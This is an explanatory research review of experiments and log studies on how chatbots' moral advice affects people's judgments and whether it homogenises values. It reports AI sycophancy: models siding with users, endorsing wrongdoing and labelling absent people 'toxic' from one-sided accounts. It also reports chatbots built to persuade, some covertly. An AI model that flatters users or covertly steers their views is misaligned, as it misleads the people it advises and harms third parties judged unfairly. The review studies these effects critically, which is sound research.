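The main evidence that they do comes from research on sycophancy. Early tests checked whether a model gave way when a user insisted on a false claim. *ELEPHANT* (2025) points out that this doesn't work well for personal advice, because people asking for advice often make no explicit claim. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often models endorsed what the user had done, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases.

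That result shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but they might have been lenient towards everyone, not just towards whoever was asking. The forum had condemned every author in the set, so a model could disagree only by being more lenient, and one that flipped a coin would have scored 50%. Two other findings are better evidence that the models took the user's side. On 3,027 general advice questions, they endorsed users' actions much more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. In the separate tests mentioned earlier, models also tended to affirm both sides of the same conflict.

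Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how sycophancy affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot made either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, those given the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right, by about 2 points in the first experiment and 1 point in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. They nevertheless rated the advice as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

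These effects are substantial and consistent with the hardening hypothesis. But the experiments had no comparison group that received no advice, so it is unclear whether some of the gap arose because the less flattering replies made people doubt themselves.

### How common sycophancy is in practice

Anthropic's 2026 study found sycophancy in 9% of real conversations in which users sought personal guidance from Claude, less than the 51% figure might suggest. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). In a typical case, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% where they didn't.

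Cheng's group counted every explicit endorsement in cases chosen because the user was in the wrong, while Anthropic looked for excessive agreement in whatever cases people brought. Anthropic also used one Claude model to grade others. Newer models may do better. In tests that continued real conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance.

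Researchers disagree about whether standard tests understate or overstate sycophancy. *SyPS* (2026) found that models' moral affirmation changes with cues such as distress or a wish for validation, so tests that describe a situation neutrally may understate sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) found that common measures are closely tied to conversational receptiveness (signs of engaging with the other person's view), so a model that disagrees courteously could look more sycophantic than it is.

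Some users go further and let the AI make moral judgments for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for signs of this. Severe cases, in which a user systematically left moral judgments to Claude, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In the moderate and severe cases, nearly all the users had asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong". The verdicts were most often about other people in the users' lives, whom Claude called "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users rarely disputed these verdicts.

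This looks like an unusual kind of moral deference, because Claude knew those people only through the user's description. A user who defers to a verdict based on their own one-sided account is largely deferring to their own view, and becomes more confident in it.

### Whether the two hypotheses conflict

The hypotheses make opposite predictions about verdicts, but both could be right about reasons. Suppose a couple quarrel about how often his mother visits, and each consults Claude separately. Huang and colleagues found that "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" were especially characteristic of Claude's relationship advice. Claude might tell each of them that they are right to protect their boundaries. They would still disagree about the visits, but both would now argue about boundaries and might not mention what a son owes his mother.

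There is some evidence that reasons drop out in this way. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) tests for the missing religious perspectives mentioned earlier. If a chatbot leaves these out, it could side with a believer and then with an atheist, and give both the same secular reasons. But none of these studies tested this directly by comparing the reasons a chatbot gives to opposite sides of one dispute.

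Even for verdicts, a model's influence may depend on whether the user has already taken a side. People in the middle of a quarrel usually have, and the model can support them. A manager who can't decide whether to dismiss a worker who missed shifts to nurse a parent has no side to support, so the model's own leaning is more likely to determine the decision. If so, chatbots would make undecided people more alike while leaving committed people as far apart as ever.

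Officials can also show which side they favour without meaning to. One benefits officer might write that a claimant "failed to declare" her earnings, and another that she "didn't realise" she had to. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) classes a chatbot's building on a user's loaded description of an absent person as a form of sycophancy. A chatbot with this fault would preserve the difference between the two officers' views of the claimant.

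Reducing sycophancy could therefore increase homogenisation. To train a model not to side with each user, developers need another standard for a good answer, and a model that holds firmly to one standard will give the same verdict to people who disagree with each other. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) states that its method reduces sycophancy relative to particular targets but does not establish what the best response would be.

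### What logs leave out

Conversation logs do not record what users do afterwards. Anthropic says it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, though 22% mentioned also seeking support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. Sharma and colleagues found no case in which someone had demonstrably adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own, but they could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation. They did find people who had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, making comments like "it wasn't me".

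Approval of advice does not show that the advice had any effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI nor the human advisers changed what participants did when real incentives were at stake.

Most of the detailed evidence about moral advice comes from Claude, whose users are not representative of the population. Outside researchers often use WildChat instead, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but its users know that others will see their conversations, and about 95% of users appear only once. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, avoided both problems by paying 300 regular users to donate their ChatGPT histories, which covered almost two years on average. The share of conversations in which users followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from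 about 11% to almost 50%. The suggestions were about where to take the conversation next, so following one does not mean accepting a moral judgment. Researchers could in principle use histories like these to study whether a person's moral views drift over time, which separate conversations cannot show.

A further difficulty with company logs is that privacy rules prevent researchers from reading the conversations they classify. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups studied its data through an automated tool. The Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. But Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask the tool to name a problem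 in every conversation, it will name one even when there is none.

The pilot also left out business accounts and software that organisations build on Claude, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes enterprise use. A judge or benefits officer who consults a chatbot through an employer's account would not appear in either dataset.

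## Experiments on whether people follow AI moral advice

Experiments can show whether a chatbot's advice changes people's moral judgments, because researchers can give similar groups opposite advice about the same dilemma and compare their answers. Conversation logs don't allow this comparison, since they don't show what users would have decided without the chatbot. In most of the experiments below, people read one piece of advice about an invented case and answered a minute or two later.

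### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

Several of the other experiments build on one from December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, changing the wording slightly and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

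They then recruited 1,851 people in the United States and showed each person a version of the trolley problem with one of these answers. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that the same text came from a human "moral advisor".

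In the bridge dilemma, 63% of participants who read ChatGPT's argument for sacrificing one person to save others thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% of those who read its argument against. When the same texts were attributed to a moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. The difference between advisers fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. ChatGPT's advice also influenced judgments in the switch dilemma, where the adviser's identity made no detectable difference.

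Most participants didn't notice the influence. About 80% said they would have given the same answer without the advice, but the answers they said they would have given still depended on which advice they had read. Only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people (41%) who could afterwards say who had advised them and what the advice was. They planned this restriction in advance, and it makes sense for testing how advice affects people who take it in. But people who have not taken in the advice can hardly follow it, so the effect on everyone who saw it was probably smaller.

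The experiment also had no group that judged the dilemmas without advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), a study in Japan, included one. Of its 1,925 participants, 111 received no advice and the other 1,814 were split among 16 groups, so each moral comparison has about 110 people per group. Half of the 16 groups answered non-moral questions, such as whether to take a smaller payment now or a larger one in a year.

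Without advice, 50.5% of participants thought it right to pull the switch and 22.5% thought it right to push the stranger off the bridge. GPT-4's advice for or against pulling the switch moved judgments in the same direction, whether participants thought it came from ChatGPT or from an expert in morality. Advice attributed to either source had no detectable effect on judgments about pushing the stranger.

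Ikeda suggests that Japanese people may be especially hard to argue out of their aversion to pushing someone to his death. A later Japanese experiment, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, casts some doubt on this. It found that 36.9% of 130 participants reversed their judgment about the bridge dilemma after ChatGPT argued against their view, although some of them had at first judged that pushing was right. Another possible explanation for Ikeda's result is that the analysis included all participants, even any who had only skimmed the advice.

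### Advice without reasons

A chatbot's moral advice can include arguments, which might explain its influence. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this in May 2023 with a preregistered analysis plan. They gave the bridge dilemma to a new sample, of whom 1,269 passed the same recall questions. Some participants read one of ChatGPT's original answers. Others read the same answer with the arguments removed, leaving little but the verdict.

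| Experiment and adviser | Reasons given? | Approve of pushing when advised to push | Approve of pushing when advised not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, moral adviser | Yes | 72% | 17% |
| 2022, ChatGPT | Yes | 63% | 25% |
| 2023, moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| 2023, moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |
| 2023, ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| 2023, ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

Removing the arguments did not make the advice less influential. With ChatGPT as the adviser, the two kinds of advice produced results 43 points apart when reasons were given and 54 points apart when they were not. Each group had about 160 people, so a large advantage for reasoned advice would have shown up.

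Verdicts given without arguments influenced participants no less than verdicts with arguments, which suggests that the verdict itself had the effect. One possible explanation is moral deference. Another is anchoring, in which a suggestion pulls people's answers towards it whether or not they trust its source, much as an arbitrary number can influence someone's guess at a price. Deference should weaken when people think less of the adviser. Participants rated ChatGPT's moral authority below the human adviser's but followed both about equally, which fits anchoring better.

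Krügel and colleagues favour a third explanation, that moral dilemmas are unpleasant and any advice offers a way out. Participants who had followed ChatGPT rated its advice as more plausible than those who had followed the identical text from the moral adviser. The researchers take this as a sign that people accept the advice first and look for a justification afterwards. They put the idea more tentatively in the published version, *Justification optional*.

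The experiment can't exclude a less worrying explanation. The arguments about the bridge are short and familiar: five lives are worth more than one, and nobody may use a person to stop the trolley. Advice without reasons may be enough to remind participants of one of them. In that case, participants would still be persuaded by reasons they thought of themselves.

### Being convinced or deferring

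*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies designed to distinguish people who find the AI's reasons convincing from people who defer to the AI. The studies used everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. Participants in Britain answered on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

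The researchers looked for two signs of deference. If people defer to an adviser's standing, they should follow advice more often when they respect the adviser. If they defer instead of weighing the reasons, they should follow a bare recommendation as often as one with good reasons.

In the first study, 189 people read advice that supposedly came from either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end of the scale than those who read altruistic advice. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than ChatGPT, but this made no detectable difference to how far they followed the advice.

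In the second experiment, 490 people judged a dilemma, asked a chatbot called AdviceAI some questions of their own, then read its advice on the dilemma and judged again. AdviceAI gave half of them sensible answers to their questions and the other half useless ones. For example, when asked what to do about teammates who don't pull their weight, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated this version far lower, but its selfish advice on the dilemma still shifted their judgments by about 18 points, as much as the sensible version's did.

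The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its recommendation, which was always the selfish option. Some participants got good reasons, and others got ridiculous ones, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated at $200. Others got no reasons, only a restatement of the situation at similar length. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding good reasons made no statistically detectable difference. The ridiculous reasons moved people 7 points the other way.

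Landes and colleagues conclude that people check advice for obvious faults and, if it seems good enough, follow it regardless of the adviser's track record. Advice backfired when it came with ridiculous reasons, which also counts against simple anchoring, since an anchor should pull judgments in the same direction whatever reasons come with it. However, the researchers had not predicted the backfiring and advise caution about it.

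The combined averages imply that advice with good reasons moved people by about 10 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation did. That difference could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out that reasons added several points. The results therefore support the conclusion that a bare recommendation has much of the effect of advice with good reasons, but they don't establish the finding that good reasons add nothing.

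Among people who received good reasons or none, the average answer fell from 25 to 17 on a scale from −50 (fully selfish) to 50 (fully altruistic). The group still leaned towards the altruistic choice, so people did not simply defer to the advice.

In a Moscow experiment reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, people conformed more to a supposed AI's answers when each came with a sentence or two of moral justification. The effect was large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. Participants answered 18 dilemmas aloud, each time after hearing the "AI" answer. They believed they were hearing an AI system, but an assistant was playing recordings in a robotic voice. On 12 of the dilemmas, the "AI" chose the option that went against accepted moral norms.

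This experiment had 165 people across four groups, far fewer than the 1,269 in the other one, but both results could be right. An answer that seems wrong to people may fail the "good enough" check unless it comes with a justification. The bridge results don't fit this explanation well, because most people think pushing the stranger is wrong, yet a recommendation to push him influenced people even without a justification. Repetition may matter more, since people can easily go along with one odd verdict, but a dozen unexplained ones could make the AI look broken.

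### Conflicting advice and decisions already made

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, examined how people respond to advice when they receive it from both an AI and a human, and when they have already made up their minds. Participants who received advice from both at the same time mostly followed it if the two agreed. If the two disagreed, participants based their decisions on the content of the advice and how helpful they found it, regardless of which adviser had given it.

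This is somewhat reassuring about homogenisation. If a chatbot advises a manager to dismiss a worker and a colleague advises her not to, she has to choose between them, and different managers will choose differently. The helpfulness ratings are harder to interpret. Krügel and colleagues' participants seem to have found advice plausible because they had followed it, and people may call advice helpful for the same reason.

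In another of Wolff's experiments, participants made a decision, received advice and then decided again. They were much less likely to keep their first decision if the advice opposed it, especially for everyday decisions and for utilitarian decisions in dilemmas about sacrificing someone. Once again, AI and human advice had similar effects.

Two studies fit the suggestion that chatbots influence undecided users more than committed ones. In the Japanese experiment with counterarguments, the chatbot had more influence on people who had been less confident in their first judgment or had found it harder to make, while general trust in AI did not predict who would reverse their judgment. In the same study, older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to change their judgment on the bridge dilemma. Ikeda similarly found that people who tend to fear making the wrong decision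 changed their answers more often, whatever they thought of AI.

Chatbots that give deontological advice, based on duties, may also influence users more than those that give utilitarian advice, based on outcomes. In dilemmas about whether to sacrifice someone, Wolff found that deontological advice reliably produced more deontological choices, whereas utilitarian advice had little effect. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries, whose judgments moved towards an AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. But ChatGPT's utilitarian advice to push the stranger was very effective in both American experiments, so the question is open.

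### What people think of AI advisers

People who don't know where advice comes from tend to rate AI advice highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Aharoni and colleagues ran a version of the moral Turing test, which measures whether people can tell a machine's moral reasoning from a human's. According to *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), participants could tell the two apart and still rated GPT-4's reasoning above that of philosophy undergraduates.

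The Wharton study mentioned at the start, by Meincke and colleagues, measured how much the label "AI" affects which advice people prefer. It gave 642 people dilemmas from The Ethicist. Participants who had seen no advice preferred an AI to a human expert for 27.4% of the dilemmas. A second group compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's, knowing which was which, and preferred the AI's 46.8% of the time. A third group saw the same advice without labels and preferred the AI's 53.7% of the time.

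The label therefore lowered the AI's share by about 7 percentage points. The much larger increase from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret because the two groups had different information and answered different questions. The first group said whose advice they would want, and the second said which advice was more useful. The study measured only preferences and ratings, so it can't show whether anyone would have acted on the advice.

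According to Penn Today, Appiah attributes the AI's success to its persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". None of these studies tested that explanation, but it bears on homogenisation. If people like AI advice because it is close to their culture's average view, the advice they find most appealing would also draw them towards that average.

People often distrust AI advisers even when they agree with them. The University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions is still some way off* describes participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision but still expected to disagree with the adviser in future. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none mentioned following the AI blindly.

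Such statements are weak evidence that people resist the advice, because many of Krügel and colleagues' participants wrongly thought it had not affected them. In the 12-country study, people trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but their judgments still moved towards the AI's advice. Distrust may matter more by keeping people from asking a chatbot at all. Experiments can't detect this effect if they give participants advice they didn't ask for.

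### How far the results reach

In nearly all the direct comparisons, the same advice influenced people about as much when they thought a human had written it as when they thought a chatbot had. So chatbots don't seem to have any special moral influence on individual readers. But one chatbot can advise millions of people, far more than a human adviser could.

The effects may also have been equal because participants were trying to be cooperative. Someone who reads a dilemma, then advice, then a question can guess that the researchers are interested in the advice, and may use it whoever supposedly wrote it. The dilemma was also hypothetical, so the answers had no real consequences, and advice had no effect in the earlier experiment with real incentives.

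Many of the participants came from online panels in the United States, Britain and Japan, and people who answer surveys for small payments may have little reason to think hard about a stranger's dilemma. The Japanese experiment with counterarguments suggests that the effect is not confined to such panels, because its older participants came from a pool originally sampled at random from a residents' register. But the experiment had no comparison group, so some participants who reversed a judgment might have done so just because someone asked again.

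Most of these experiments measured the effect of advice only once, immediately after giving it, although *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports effects still present two weeks later. Chatbots' advice also changes quickly. By the time of the 2023 experiment, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side, so the researchers had to reuse its answers from December 2022.

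### Why following advice need not reduce variety

These experiments compare averages, so they are evidence of a shift in people's average judgments. For yes-or-no judgments, a simple measure of spread is the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree, which is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes.

In the 2023 experiment, 70% of those who read ChatGPT's reasons for pushing the stranger approved of doing so, so two of them picked at random would disagree 42% of the time. Among those who read its reasons against, 27% approved, and two of them would disagree 39% of the time. If half the population had read each answer, as could have happened with the inconsistent ChatGPT of December 2022, two people would have disagreed 50% of the time, the maximum possible. Two of Ikeda's unadvised participants would have disagreed 35% of the time. The advice changed many minds, but if Americans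 start from a similar position, it did not make them agree more often in any of these cases.

Landes and colleagues' third study provides more direct evidence. Everyone who received advice with good reasons or with no reasons was told to take the selfish option. Their average answer moved towards that option, but the standard deviation of their answers rose from 31.5 to 34.8. The simple advice equation predicts a fall, because it assumes that everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the advice. Most likely, people began bunched towards the altruistic end, and then some moved a long way while others did not move. The researchers were not testing for a change in spread, so this evidence is only suggestive.

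A chatbot that always argues against the user, as in the Japanese experiment, would also tend to preserve disagreement. If people start out split 70% to 30% and a third of each side switches, the split becomes about 57% to 43%.

In all these cases the advice broke up a majority. Advice that agrees with the majority should have the opposite effect, and on an evenly divided question any consistent advice makes people's judgments more alike. The switch dilemma in Ikeda's study is the clearest example, because participants without advice split almost evenly and advice in either direction produced a majority. Russo and colleagues found that models tend to repeat a single verdict on such divisive questions, so following a chatbot is most likely to reduce the variety of people's judgments there.

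## Experiments on lasting change and on whether people grow more alike

Chatbots can narrow a population's range of moral views only if their influence outlasts the conversation or people keep going back to them. Most of the experiments that gave people a single piece of advice tested neither possibility. Other researchers have followed people for weeks, and one team measured whether people's values became more alike after they talked to ordinary chatbots.

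### Separating rules from outcomes

Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may be strongly attached to the rule against killing or may just care little about the extra lives, and their answer to one dilemma can't show which. Lyu and colleagues had participants discuss dilemmas with either a rule-based or an outcome-based chatbot. To separate the two explanations, they used process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced in 2013.

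The method uses two sets of ten dilemmas. In the conflict set, a harmful act leads to the better outcome, so rules and outcomes point in opposite directions. In the agreement set, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so both ways of judging reject it. Killing a stranger to save five people would belong in the conflict set, and killing a stranger to save an empty trolley from damage would belong in the agreement set. Two scores follow from the answers:

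U = share of harms rejected in the agreement set − share rejected in the conflict set

D = share of harms rejected in the conflict set ÷ (1 − U)

U measures utilitarian leaning and is high when someone accepts harm only where it produces a better outcome. D measures deontological leaning by estimating how often the person rejects harm when outcomes aren't deciding the answer.

Suppose Ana rejects nine of the ten harms in the agreement set and five of the ten in the conflict set. Her U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her D is 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83. Ben rejects six in the agreement set and two in the conflict set, so his U is also 0.4, but his D is 0.33. They care equally about outcomes, but Ana is much more attached to rules. D can't be calculated for a person who always goes by outcomes, because their U is 1 and the formula would divide by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to leave out five such people across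 their two experiments.

### What remained after two weeks

In the first experiment, people answered all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and two weeks after that they answered alone again. Of the 160 people who started, 34 dropped out.

Over those two weeks, the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations in deontological leaning (about 60% remained) and from 0.98 to 0.73 in utilitarian leaning (about 75% remained). Each chatbot had raised the leaning it was built on without clearly lowering the other.

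Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments. But the last test used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed, so some participants may have remembered their answers. A two-week gap makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In the second experiment, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas, either alone or with one of the two chatbots. They then rated, on seven-point scales, 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had never discussed. By raising people's deontological leaning, the rule-based chatbot lowered their estimated support for ten of the policies, and their willingness to vote for all 11. Most of these effects were between 0.2 and 0.5 points.

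The policies included a right to choose abortion, compulsory vaccination, a near-ban on private guns and the torture of terrorists. The chatbot seems to have made people warier of change in general. It had not moved them to the left or right, since people who oppose one of these policies often favour another. Lyu and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that judging by rules strengthens omission bias, and that approving a new policy feels more like acting than keeping the old one does.

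These policy estimates are weaker evidence than the shifts in moral leaning. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots, but not to moral leanings, so the link between a person's leaning and their policy views is a correlation. People also rated the policies straight after the conversations, so it is unclear whether the effect would have lasted.

The outcome-based chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind on any policy, although it clearly strengthened people's utilitarian leaning. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, because people who agree that outcomes matter can still disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be. A chatbot could therefore lead a whole population to the same moral principle and leave its political disagreements largely unchanged.

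### Spread among people who shared a chatbot

Everyone in each of Lyu and colleagues' groups had the same adviser, so the standard deviation within each group gives a rough test of homogenisation.

| Chatbot and leaning measured | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, deontological | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Rule-based, utilitarian | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Outcome-based, deontological | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
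| Outcome-based, utilitarian | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

People who used the same chatbot became more varied on most of these measures, and the only drop in variation, in the first row, was trivial. The result was similar in the second experiment, which had a comparison group without a chatbot. Users of the rule-based chatbot differed from one another about as much as people who judged alone, and users of the outcome-based one differed more.

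The simple advice equation again fails to predict this, probably because some people fully adopted the chatbot's principles and others ignored them. Part of the increase in the third row may also come from the method, because as U approaches 1, D depends on fewer and fewer answers and becomes erratic. Lyu and colleagues did not test whether any of these changes in spread were larger than chance would produce.

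### A chatbot that pulled people towards the middle

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* tested a chatbot that was, in effect, built to make moral judgments more alike. On a scale from 1 to 9, the 53 participants, mostly students in Hong Kong, rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, they talked with the chatbot for five minutes. For half of the acts, it tried to lower any rating above 5 and raise any below 5. For the other half, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether cats or dogs are better.

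Twenty-six people had given ratings on both sides of the midpoint and returned for the follow-up. Their low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and 4.7 two weeks later, while their high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then 7.0. The gap between the two averages shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3.

The researchers summarised the effect in a persuasion index, which is the movement in the chatbot's intended direction as a proportion of the first rating. The index was 0.087 after the persuasive conversations and −0.020 after the neutral ones. Two weeks later the figures were 0.158 and 0.030. The researchers say the effect strengthened over time, but the index for the neutral conversations also rose. The difference between the two grew only from 0.107 to 0.128, which in such a small sample is no real evidence that the effect strengthened.

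Another problem is that extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, even without advice. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled this out as an explanation. The neutral conversations are a weak check on it, though, because the average rating for those acts combined high and low ratings, whose opposite drifts could have cancelled out.

The effect was also narrow. People's views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved shifted slightly at first, but the overall difference had disappeared two weeks later.

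### Ordinary assistants and people's values

The chatbots in these experiments had a position to promote. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested chatbots that had none and also measured whether people became more alike.

They gave 200 Americans three real dilemmas, one after another. In one, a young man who pays half his family's rent and looks after a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease two hours away. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the person facing it and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

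Before writing their advice on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers told each model to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed text that AI models had written about the same dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Respondents read descriptions of people with various aims and rate from 1 to 6 how similar each one is to them. The answers fall into four groups:

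- openness to change, such as independence and new experiences
- self-enhancement, such as achievement and power
- conservation, such as security and tradition
- self-transcendence, such as concern for other people

Schwartz calls the first two personal and the last two social. Someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores.

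All three groups of chatbot users moved from the social side of the scale to the personal side. Compared with people who had read the fixed text, the shift was 0.37 standard deviations for Gemini, 0.46 for Claude and 0.51 for ChatGPT. It came mainly from a greater emphasis on self-enhancement. People rated concern for others almost as highly as before, but it counted for less relative to their other values. By the end of the third dilemma, the shift had almost disappeared.

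The three models moved people in almost exactly the same direction, so giving people a choice among these three would not have prevented the shift. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the shift reflects the priorities of rich Western societies, which earlier tests have found in many models. But the conversations took several minutes longer than reading the text, so a few more minutes spent thinking about the dilemma, or discussing it with a friend, might have had the same effect.

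The shift may have faded quickly because the models had no position to promote, but the tests also differed. In the two-week experiments, people judged the same cases again after discussing them. Rahman and colleagues' participants faced a harder test of lasting influence, because they had moved on to a new dilemma and were describing their values in general.

### Rankings and the strength behind them

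Rahman and colleagues separated differences in which values people put first from differences in how far they rate those values above the rest. In the example below, four managers rate the importance of compassion and of following rules from 1 to 6.

| Manager | Compassion and rules, before | Compassion and rules, after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5.5 and 2.5 | 5 and 3 |
| Ben | 4.5 and 3.5 | 5 and 3 |
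| Carla | 2.5 and 5.5 | 3 and 5 |
| Dev | 3.5 and 4.5 | 3 and 5 |

Both times, Ana and Ben put compassion first and Carla and Dev put rules first, so the managers disagree about priorities as much as before. But Ana and Carla used to feel much more strongly about their priorities than Ben and Dev did, and now all four feel equally strongly, so Ana and Ben have become identical even though neither changed their ranking.

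The real participants changed somewhat like these managers, but only later. Immediately after the conversations, the overall spread of their values had not clearly narrowed. Their rankings had become about 18% more varied relative to those of the people who read the text, though the statistical evidence was weak. After the third dilemma, differences in strength had shrunk by 39% relative to the comparison group. Differences in ranking had shrunk by about 5%, well within what chance would produce.

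The 39% figure compares the change among chatbot users with the change among people who read the fixed text. With ranking and strength combined, the spread of values fell by 8% to 22% in the three chatbot groups and rose by 11.5% in the reading group. A large part of the difference therefore comes from people who never talked to a chatbot, and it isn't clear why their values became more varied.

The timing is also odd. If the chatbots were making people more alike, the effect should have been greatest right after the conversation, but it appeared only after the average shift had disappeared. The result did hold under five other definitions of spread and did not depend on any single participant. For Claude users alone, it was too small to be statistically reliable. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could consistently detect only changes of about a quarter or more in overall spread,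 so it could easily have missed a modest convergence in rankings.

The advice people wrote did not become more alike either, compared with the reading group's. This is surprising at first, because each model gave very similar replies to everyone who discussed the same dilemma. People seem to have picked up the parts specific to their own conversations. However, everyone in the reading group had seen the same AI text about a given dilemma. If shared AI text makes advice more uniform, it would do so in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

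If the narrowing in strength is real, it could matter even if rankings stay the same. When everyone who holds a view is lukewarm about it, the view is less likely to get the able and committed defence that Mill wanted. But people who feel less strongly may also find it easier to compromise.

### Persuaders and ordinary assistants

Models can be very persuasive when instructed to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants discussed British policy with either a model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes.

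*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI models with people, including elite debaters, and part of the research involved real donations to charity. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the models moved people's views about 5 points further than debaters and professional canvassers did, and also got people to donate more.

Some of this influence lasts. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on experiments in which chatbots argued for political positions or candidates. After a month, about half of the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States.

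Tadepalli argues that no comparable influence has appeared outside such studies. An experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, suggests a reason. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had an unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

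Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force users to keep reading an argument.

This is good evidence that a slant in everyday use need not have much cumulative effect over two months. It is less reassuring about moral advice, because people who ask whether to move a parent into a care home have raised the subject themselves and want an answer. The experiment also concerned economic policy, and its chatbot argued against each person's existing view, whereas a shared moral adviser would push everyone in the same direction.

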